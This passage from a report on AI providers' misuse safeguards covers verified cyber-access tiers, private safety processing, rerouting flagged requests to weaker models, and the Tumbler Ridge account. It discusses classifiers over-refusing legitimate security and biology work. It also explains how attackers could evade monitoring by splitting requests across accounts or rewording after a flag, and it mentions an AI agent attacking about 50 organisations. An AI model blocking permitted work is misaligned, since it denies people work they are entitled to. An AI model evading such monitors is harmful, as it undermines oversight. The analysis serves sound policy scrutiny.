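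Customer review also costs money. Help Net Security's September article *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) told security teams at regulated firms that they were now responsible for staffing the alert queue. Gogia similarly argued that OpenAI's design moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A large bank has people to do this work around the clock, but a small software company may leave a serious alert unread over a weekend. In that case, the alert will go unhandled unless the provider acts on its own copy.

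Misuse is harder to detect when it is spread over several customers. Suppose the thief has API keys from five firms and sends four requests through each, and that the software needs about ten related requests to recognise an attack. A provider that stored everything could examine all 20 together. With five separate stores under five different encryption keys, each store contains only four of the requests, so the software raises no alert. Providers could use their metadata to connect alerts from different firms, but only after the software has raised them.

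Both companies cite misuse across accounts as a reason for their systems. A single customer can have many accounts, but neither announcement describes a way to compare text that different customers hold. This gap matters because Anthropic's original case for retention included state-sponsored campaigns, whose operators have the means and motive to use more than one victim's account. It matters less for an operation that runs through a single account. Help Net Security describes one that Anthropic reported in September, in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Scans of one customer's traffic could detect that pattern if all the agents used that customer's key.

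False positives are another difficulty. Anthropic says human review of flags adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing mistakes. Under its system, the customer's staff do this review. Under OpenAI's, the company may have to decide whether to restrict an account knowing only the category and severity, and a person who can read the text checks it later, if the customer appeals. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about false positives beyond the customer's option to investigate and share information.

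That option is least useful to customers with the strictest duties of confidentiality. A law firm, for example, might have to choose between losing access to the model and breaking its client's confidence by showing OpenAI a privileged document to prove its request was innocent.

The providers also lose a way to learn from mistakes. Anthropic had planned to use the text it retained to find and correct false positives. Under the new system it cannot see the text and has promised not to train classifiers on it. It can still learn from customers' reports about alerts, but a missed attack produces no alert to report. If the software does worse on banks' traffic than on other traffic, Anthropic may not find out.

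Customers depend on the provider's description of the software. Gogia thinks that such a system is entirely feasible and that the difficulty lies in verifying it. Customers can see in their audit logs when the software opened the stored files, and they can read every alert, but they can't learn from either what the software looks for or how much it misses. Help Net Security pointed out in September that Anthropic had not disclosed how long a stretch of traffic its software considers at once. The 30 days' storage implies an upper limit. There is a reasonable case for keeping the figure secret, since an attacker who knew it could space requests further apart, but the secrecy also prevents customers from judging how much protection they have.

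Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. These were large buyers who chose to take part, and their published comments are mostly about who holds the data and the keys. The comments are good evidence that the design meets the needs of regulated companies, but weak evidence that it catches attackers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an independent audit. OpenAI's documentation cites the company's technical white paper for more detail on Private Retention, but a company's description of its own system cannot replace outside testing.

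Some of the most sensitive conversations fall outside both systems. Private Safety Processing does not extend to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic's version is for eligible organisations. Consumers never had ZDR, so the new systems leave their privacy unchanged. If a classifier flags someone's conversation about an illness, the provider's reviewers may be able to read it, but they cannot read a bank's flagged conversation. Individuals would struggle to set up cloud storage and manage keys themselves, but OpenAI's option of storing encrypted text on its own servers would at least remove the need to set up storage.

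Coverage for businesses also has gaps. On Anthropic's own platform, the system covers requests made through the main interface for sending messages to Claude, in a workspace set up for the purpose. Exame reports that it does not automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the customer's agents. OpenAI's Private Retention likewise supports only a few text services and excludes its agents interface. Both companies justify scanning across requests partly by the risk that agents will go beyond their instructions during long tasks. Customers that run their agents on these hosted services therefore benefit least from the new design, even though the case for it is strongest there.

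## Verified access for security work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks before criminals do, and the testers need much the same code as the criminals. A classifier has access to a tester's request but not to the contract that makes the work legal. Anthropic explained in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most security work for this reason.

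Anthropic's and OpenAI's models block less of security professionals' work if the professionals prove who they are and accept stricter conditions. This is opt-in monitoring tied to a tier of access, although the two companies differ in how much extra monitoring participants accept. Developers who only want to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts don't need to join these programs.

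OpenAI started first, launching Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for the programme with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix the flaws or from someone who plans to exploit them. An identity check gives information about who is asking, but it cannot show that the target has agreed to a particular test.

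Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which gave vetted security teams fewer blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. The original CVP gave every member the same level of access. One member published the approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), in which Anthropic agreed to lift its default blocks on penetration testing and similar work. The change applied to one account, covered only the uses the member had described, and was subject to "ongoing monitoring". Anthropic kept blocking work on ransomware, mass data theft and the systems attackers use to control machines they have taken over.

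### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged the two programmes into a new CVP with three tiers. Members of every tier can use Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The help article *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens up | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
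| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

For Defense Access, applicants verify their own or their business's identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Red Team Access requires much more. A company's own testing team must document the company's security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A firm that tests other companies' systems needs one recognised credential in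 its own name, such as an accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Applicants for Specialized Access, the top tier, must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use.

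Anthropic also sets rules on account security, because a thief who took over a member's account would get a model with fewer blocks. Organisations with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they must use phishing-resistant sign-in and stop using long-lived keys. The two upper tiers already require phishing-resistant sign-in, along with company email domains, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Anthropic mostly relies on organisations to attest that they meet these rules, but its console enforces some of them. For example, a Red Team workspace stays inactive until an administrator has turned off API keys.

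Organisations in the upper tiers may add only people from the team named in the application, and every administrator of the account counts towards the limit. An organisation that exceeds the limit loses special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The CVP does not loosen the safeguards for other fields, such as biology.

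Anthropic tested how much each access tier allows by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results. Without CVP access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. That 68% success rate is about the same as the 67.6% the model reaches without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

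The safeguards still block most attacks of this kind in the Defense tier. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 57% of the time, but would also leave about nine blocked attempts for Anthropic to notice. In the Red Team tier, the safeguards did not interfere with these attacks, so protection there depends on vetting, account security and whatever monitoring finds later. The test does not measure how often the Defense tier blocks legitimate work, which matters more to most members. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users will still sometimes be wrongly blocked.

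### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber as part of Daybreak, its set of security products. Users without approval get standard safeguards. Approved users get Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, or Daybreak Red, for advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research. OpenAI ties each level to particular models.

| Models | Standard | Blue | Red |
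|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Blue members therefore get fewer refusals only on OpenAI's older models, unless their organisation has Red approval. Blue users in those organisations can also get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models. At Anthropic, even the lowest tier includes the strongest models, with some of the blocks left in place.

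After OpenAI approves a company, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for chosen staff or for one API project. The user then turns it on in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or the company's software specifies Daybreak in its API request. These steps keep routine work under the normal safeguards and make it less likely that staff will use the looser ones by accident. They give little protection against a thief who controls an approved account, since the thief can also turn Daybreak on.

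OpenAI's main defence against account theft is to require individual members to have a paid plan, turn on the Advanced Account Security setting and use at least one physical security key. The key stores a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces the password. The passkey must not be copyable to another device, so one saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check links a real person to the account, and the key protects that account at each later login. OpenAI gave existing members until October 1, 2026 to comply. Organisations follow a separate process.

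Daybreak members may use it only for their own internal work and may test other people's systems only with explicit permission. OpenAI forbids them to build it into anything their customers use, and refers firms that want to do this to a separate partner programme. Such a rule exists because vetting a firm reveals nothing about its customers.

Anthropic allows more, since a CVP member can apply for approval to do security work for clients if its own staff operate Claude and the clients receive only finished work that staff have reviewed. With Defense Access, a member can also seek approval for a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

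### How each programme treats stored prompts

Anthropic requires CVP members to accept data retention so that it can monitor for cyber misuse, and by default it also requires human review of automated flags. This is a real concession for a business with zero data retention (ZDR), which under the original CVP had to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on.

Some organisations can now avoid the condition. The September exemption did not cover the verified-access programmes, but the October rules let an organisation with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos use every CVP model with ZDR for internal work. Eligible organisations will also be able to keep the records themselves through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

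Anthropic says that Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the CVP requires by default. For now, Anthropic therefore admits to the program only those Bedrock customers that are exempt from retention, whose text nobody reviews.

The exemption also seems to apply in every tier. An exempt company with Red Team Access would have a model that completed two thirds of the attack scenarios without being blocked, and Anthropic would have no stored text to search for patterns. This is the weakest combination in the programme, because only the remaining real-time blocks, the entry checks and the account rules would protect against a dishonest tester.

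OpenAI decides access and data retention separately, so Daybreak approval neither grants ZDR nor removes it. GPT-6 Cyber is an exception. Before a project with ZDR can use that model, it must set up Private Safety Processing, which scans requests without letting OpenAI staff read them, and the organisation must list the network addresses its requests will come from. Red organisations can apparently use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber with ZDR and without this scanning.

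For many members, the difference between the two companies is smaller than it looks because OpenAI also keeps API logs by default. There is no difference for individuals on ordinary Claude and ChatGPT plans, whose conversations the provider can store anyway. These individuals give up their anonymity by joining.

### One researcher, two applications

A hypothetical researcher works alone, finding flaws in companies' software and reporting them for bug bounties. She has paid subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, and both models have refused to help her analyse a piece of malware.

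At Anthropic, the researcher applies as an individual through an online portal. Persona, a company that checks identities, asks for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example during an appeal, but stores no copies. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention. The researcher then describes her work and accepts the terms.

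Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days and is sometimes faster. AppSec Santa (2026), a site about software security, describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked one morning in May and whom Anthropic approved that afternoon. Access turns on automatically after approval and covers only the applicant. Our researcher can now use Claude to take the malware apart and confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

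How much experience she needs is less clear. Help Net Security and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* both describe the individual route as open to researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. The current help article lists no such requirement, so students and beginners cannot be sure whether they qualify.

Writing exploits belongs to the Red Team tier, which is closed to her however good her record is. This could be awkward, because confirming a flaw and building an exploit for it are often stages of the same job. Bug bounty work counts as internal use if she does it independently and within the programme's rules. If a client hires her to test its systems, she needs a further approval, and the application includes the name and title of a company officer who signs off. Someone without a registered business may struggle to provide one.

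At OpenAI, applicants have to secure their account before they can begin the identity check. They register a physical security key, buying one if necessary, and a second secure sign-in method, then turn on Advanced Account Security. Persona then checks their government ID. OpenAI also runs other know-your-customer checks and considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, so it can refuse someone whose ID is genuine.

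If OpenAI approves her, she gets Daybreak Blue. She turns on the switch and chooses GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, because Blue does not reduce refusals on the newer models. She cannot apply for Red or any of the Cyber models, although OpenAI says a few individuals have Red access as an exception.

Anthropic allows several attempts at the identity check, offers a contact form for people who still fail, and lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* reported passing the identity check but getting the same failure message after four or five attempts. The user found Anthropic's process clear and smooth. A reply said that OpenAI's programme did not support retries or appeals.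 Under OpenAI's current guidance, applicants can try again when the page offers it, but a different result is not guaranteed.

### Documents, delays and closed doors

Both companies' identity checks exclude some honest people. Anthropic accepts only original, physical documents, and refuses photocopies, digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs. OpenAI's Daybreak is not available in every region. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in South Korea described many failed attempts to photograph a national ID card. The applicant then got a new passport but could not use it, because OpenAI's system rejected the account before the identity check could start.

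Account rules can also shut out existing members. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April wrote that their work email address did not qualify for Advanced Account Security. They opened a personal account on the advice of OpenAI's support staff and passed Persona's check, but was then refused. OpenAI was at fault for some of the failures and has apologised for a technical error in its verification process. After the error, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, users with similar problems said they had moved to Claude, one of them temporarily.

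These posts come from people the process failed, so they can't be used to estimate the failure rate. They do show that a mistaken refusal can last for weeks when support staff can't correct it. Researchers can switch to a competitor, as these users did, but only while at least one company approves them.

Anthropic requires organisations to apply separately for each account, and a company's Claude account and API account count as two. In the API console, members can't use the CVP in the default workspace and have to keep customer traffic in a workspace without CVP access. OpenAI has a similar rule for projects. On Anthropic's Team plan, access applies to every user, so a small firm that serves customers from that account can't separate its security work from its customer service. It would have to move to another plan or get approval for its customer service first.

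The Red Team tier is hardest for small testing firms to enter. A firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the last 12 months. A veteran tester who has just started a one-person company cannot meet those conditions, but could use the other route with a recent credit in the vulnerability catalogue in the company's name. The firm would still need to attest to the full list of security controls, including background checks. A large consultancy will already have most of this.

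Some refusals are unrelated to an applicant's skill or honesty. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed an organisation's legal environment as a factor, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It also said that Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A security firm in a country whose government can demand its tools may therefore be unable to get access, whatever it does.

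Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that the two companies were becoming a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. This objection has become somewhat weaker for Anthropic since the October revision opened Mythos models to individuals and small teams in the Defense tier. It still applies to the upper tiers, where a penetration tester who is refused access may have to compete with approved rivals.

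### How many people are inside, and who got in uninvited

Neither company appears to have published how many people have applied to these programmes, or how many it has approved or removed. The closest figure is Anthropic's for Project Glasswing, which started with about 50 partners and added about 150 in June. Without a removal rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the checks keep attackers out or whether monitoring catches those who get through.

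There is more evidence of benefits. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, and programme members and Anthropic's own scans together found more than 33,000 that have been rated critical or high in severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because the figure comes from a survey of only some partners. But the organisations sorted their findings differently, and there is no estimate of how many they would have found with an ordinary model. They were also large, carefully chosen partners, so the results are weak evidence of what an individual with Defense Access can do.

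No published report describes an approved CVP or Daybreak member using the access for an attack. There is one credible report of people using a restricted model without authorization. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*, a handful of people in a private online group gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, and used it regularly until Bloomberg reported the breach about two weeks later. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* explains that they used the credentials of a group member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI startup.

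The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and there was no sign that the group had got any further. The intruders did not need to pass any vetting, because they used the login of someone who already had access. A misuse classifier would have had little to flag, since their requests were harmless. Monitoring would have had to look for other signs, such as logins from unfamiliar devices or more activity than one contractor could produce. The later rules on company devices, outgoing traffic and named users address this kind of leak more directly than document checks do, although Anthropic has not said that the incident prompted them.

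### Verified access for biology

Anthropic and OpenAI run similar programmes for biologists, whose legitimate requests can resemble work on a weapon. Anthropic's is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which George Liu described alongside the CVP at the start of September in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Anthropic developed its biology access programme with the US government, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*.

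OpenAI's programme differs more clearly from access for security work. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. Their research must fit the organisation's mission, and they must be willing to supply further documents. An earlier scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was open only to selected institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI considered their biosafety and security controls before granting access. In describing that scheme, OpenAI admitted that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some beneficial research.

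An independent biologist therefore has no equivalent of Daybreak Blue. This is probably easier to justify than in security, where many capable researchers work alone and can point to a public record of the flaws they have reported. Most laboratory biology takes place in institutions that already supervise it, so the provider can check the institution and rely on its supervision. But this excludes people who do useful computational work without belonging to a laboratory, and an institution's reputation doesn't guarantee that everyone using its account is trustworthy.

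## Flagged requests sent to a weaker model

Verified access suits security professionals who know that classifiers will interfere with their work, but most people who trigger a classifier have not joined such a programme. When a classifier flags one of their requests, the provider can refuse to answer or reroute the request to a less capable model. Anthropic calls rerouting "fallback".

Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model lets a company release a powerful model before its classifiers are precise. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to refine the classifiers before release, which would have delayed general access to Claude Fable 5 by weeks or months. The weaker model has to lack the dangerous ability, or rerouting won't protect the public, but it also has to be capable enough to help users whose harmless requests are flagged.

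### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding tool Codex, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a label for models that could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of serious flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says there was no definitive evidence that the model could do either. But the model had passed the company's thresholds on three hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that ability and added safeguards as a precaution.

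OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. The checks applied to accounts, so a programmer flagged for one piece of work could lose the stronger model for everything else. Programmers could regain access by verifying their identity, and could report a mistake with a feedback command.

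At first, most versions of Codex did not show that the switch had happened. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan reported that GPT-5.3-Codex suddenly became much slower and felt very different on the afternoon of February 12. The subscriber turned on Codex's detailed logs and found an entry from 20:41 UTC that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had replied. Slowness alone would have been weak evidence of a switch, because another user had already found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor. That user, writing in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, hoped this was only a launch-day problem.

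The log proves that the switch happened, but not that it was a mistake, because the post does not describe the subscriber's project. The likely cause was a bug that made OpenAI's systems wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse. A commenter who described the bug at the time believed OpenAI had already fixed it. OpenAI's guidance does not give dates or the number of accounts affected. This subscriber's requests were rerouted from the afternoon into at least the evening. A later commenter in the thread reported that the rerouting had come back even though they had verified their identity. Either a fault remained or verification did not always override the classifier.

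OpenAI responded by adding a notice of the switch to a test version of Codex's command-line tool, and promised the same for its other versions within days. It also planned to check individual requests instead of accounts in most cases, so a mistake would affect only the request that caused it. These changes limit the effect of an error but don't make the classifier more accurate. Some users also resented the remedy. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, one objected to supplying a government ID and a selfie video on top of paying $2,400 a year.

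### Claude Fable 5, from June 2026

Anthropic's classifiers check every request to Fable 5. When the model launched on June 9, 2026, requests that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since added a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models to the flagged categories, and biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

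Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not last, because the original request remains in the conversation and can set off the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. Users can also report a mistaken switch. If they have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead of continuing on the weaker model. Security and biology professionals can apply for verified access.

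Companies whose software calls Fable through the API get no automatic fallback unless they set one up. A blocked request comes back with status code 200, which normally means success, plus a field giving the reason the model stopped. A program that ignores this field could treat the block as a finished answer.

Some of the launch safeguards were also hidden. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that they lowered the quality of answers to certain developers' queries without notice. By June 11, Anthropic had called this the "wrong tradeoff" and replaced it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The classifier's threshold stayed the same, so the same queries still got a worse answer, but developers could now see why. Constellation Research thought the change would not satisfy everyone but was at least more transparent.

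Many of the remaining errors are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get past. It made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and the margin seems to make attacks harder. One outside partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 public techniques for bypassing safeguards.

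The July version of the cyber classifier shows how the burden can shift to ordinary programmers. After Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities, the US government imposed export controls in June that took the model off the market. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic lists debugging among the uses its classifiers are not meant to block. Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. On that evidence, the new classifier interrupts programmers more often to close a gap that had given attackers nothing new.

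Fable launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. People asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework should now usually get Fable's answer, while questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. If the new classifier catches nearly all the risky requests the old one caught, roughly 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false positives by Anthropic's revised standard.

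### Complaints from people who defend systems

In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan counted at least ten substantive complaints about Codex's cyber checks between April and July 2026. The complaints came from people doing routine system administration, government development work and maintenance of their own code. One user wrote that the classifiers for GPT-5.6 had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security. Some of these users lost the whole answer and got a warning about their account, which is harsher than being rerouted to a weaker model.

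A related fault appeared on July 9, when OpenAI updated the automated reviewer that checks the actions Codex proposes. The new version treated sending code to a private repository, a routine task for programmers, as data theft. OpenAI restored the old reviewer four days later.

Fable drew similar complaints. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that terms central to defensive work, such as "impact analysis" and CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities), often triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at a Gates Foundation institute, reported a fallback on the first turn of essentially every session. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, this happened even when he typed only "hello!"

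Like the forum posts about failed identity checks, these reports show that errors occur but not how often. Outsiders also cannot inspect the flagged work.

The companies' figures don't show the false-positive rate either. The practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US read Anthropic's 5% as a false-positive rate, but it includes all fallbacks, even those that stopped real misuse. It is also measured by session, so a session with one flag counts the same as one with 40. Anthropic says that as of September its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and language-model development, which implies they were higher for cybersecurity, but it published no rate for any of these areas. OpenAI's "very small portion" is consistent with almost any rate.

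### What half a percent does to a long task

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, and an agent sends 200 harmless requests during one programming task. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the requests is flagged is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the task has about a 63% chance of at least one interruption. A ten-request chat at the same error rate has about a 5% chance. To bring the 200-request task down to 5%, the provider would have to cut the error rate to about one in 3,900 harmless requests.

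The task has only one false flag on average, but that flag can affect many requests. If the conversation stays on the weaker model and nobody switches it back, as might happen when an agent works overnight, the weaker model answers everything that follows. Averaged over many such tasks, it would answer about 74 of the 200 requests, or 37%. If a user watched the screen and successfully switched back each time, it would answer only one on average. With automatic switching off, the agent would stop when flagged and wait for its owner.

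Real errors are not independent, because they fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. They also repeat within a conversation, since Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats. That may explain how a greeting alone could set off a biology classifier for someone who models diseases, if the session had loaded notes about his work. In February, OpenAI's account-level checks made one programmer's errors even more dependent on each other.

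Suppose one user in 25 does security work and faces a 10% error rate, while the other 24 face 0.1%. The average error rate is still about 0.5%. Suppose also that each user runs a 200-request task.

| | Error rate per request | Chance of an interruption | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user alike | 0.5% | 63% | 1 |
| The 24 ordinary users | 0.1% | 18% | 0.2 |
| The security worker | 10% | Almost 100% | 20 |

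Only about 21% of all tasks are now interrupted, a third of the share in the first calculation. But the security worker, one person in 25, receives about 80% of the false flags and could hardly finish a task on the stronger model. At the same average rate, clustering the false flags spares most users but makes the model close to useless for a few. Famulare's experience is therefore compatible with Anthropic's session figure, and a provider that watched only its average could miss people like him entirely.

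Providers can respond by treating accounts differently. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions fine-tuning the classifiers and using "a range of account trust signals", which it does not list. Such signals could spare an established security firm many interruptions without requiring it to apply formally. But two people who send the same request might then get different models, and the newcomer would probably get the weaker one.

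### Refusal, restriction and silent logging

Providers that suspect a request have other options, and each affects a wrongly flagged user differently.

| Response | What the innocent user loses | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer | The refusal, and often the reason |
| Rerouting with a notice | Some quality, perhaps for the rest of the conversation | Which model answered |
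| Rerouting without a notice | The same quality, plus time spent looking for the cause | Nothing, unless logs name the model |
| Account restriction | Access for unrelated work too | Usually an error or a warning |
| Silent logging | Privacy | Nothing |

A refusal is more disruptive at first but is hard to misread. For example, OpenAI showed GPT-5.5 refusing to build a test exploit for a published flaw. The user saw a notice that the chat had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, with a suggestion to rephrase the request and a reference to Trusted Access. The user could then go straight to another tool.

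A rerouted user gets an answer that may look complete but contain mistakes the stronger model would have avoided. This matters most when the user can't easily check the answer, as with a long piece of code. Rerouting also spoils comparisons between models, because the test score then reflects a mixture of two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable in June because some of their test prompts were refused or sent to Opus 4.8.

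Account restriction does the most damage per mistake, because it also affects work that never looked suspicious. When OpenAI suspends API customers from its cyber models, they must contact support to regain access before the seven-day period ends. Restrictions can also be hard to recognise. OpenAI once found that its abuse and fraud systems had wrongly limited how much some accounts could use Codex. Those users had noticed their allowance running out faster than expected, which looks like a billing fault.

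Silent logging does not interrupt the user's work. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's cyber safeguards sort prompts into those to allow, monitor or block. A security worker whose prompts are monitored keeps the strong model and finishes the task. However, the provider may build up a file of suspicions that the user does not know about and cannot correct. Logging also leaves a real attacker with the full model until somebody acts on the record, so it suits requests that are risky only as part of a pattern.

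Telling users about a flag also has a drawback, because an attacker can reword the request and retry until the classifier stops flagging it. Hiding the switch would deny the attacker that feedback. Anthropic now shows the switch and makes repeated attempts more expensive. It charges for requests in biology, distillation and language-model development that it blocks before the model has answered, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. Innocent users in the charged categories pay for the blocked request and, if the conversation switches, for the weaker model's answer as well.

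## The Tumbler Ridge account: flagged, banned and not reported

When a flagged conversation is about shooting people, staff have to read it and decide whether to call the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over one ChatGPT account, which it closed without contacting the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in northern British Columbia.

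### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI gave its version in a February 26 letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case warranted a referral to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer the case because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

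*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports a claim by people suing OpenAI that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that the user had described gun violence over several days, that some employees took this as a sign of real danger, and that company leaders decided against a report. The lawsuits may draw on the Journal's reporting, so the two accounts do not necessarily confirm each other.

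The 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The article made the account ban public ten days after the attack.

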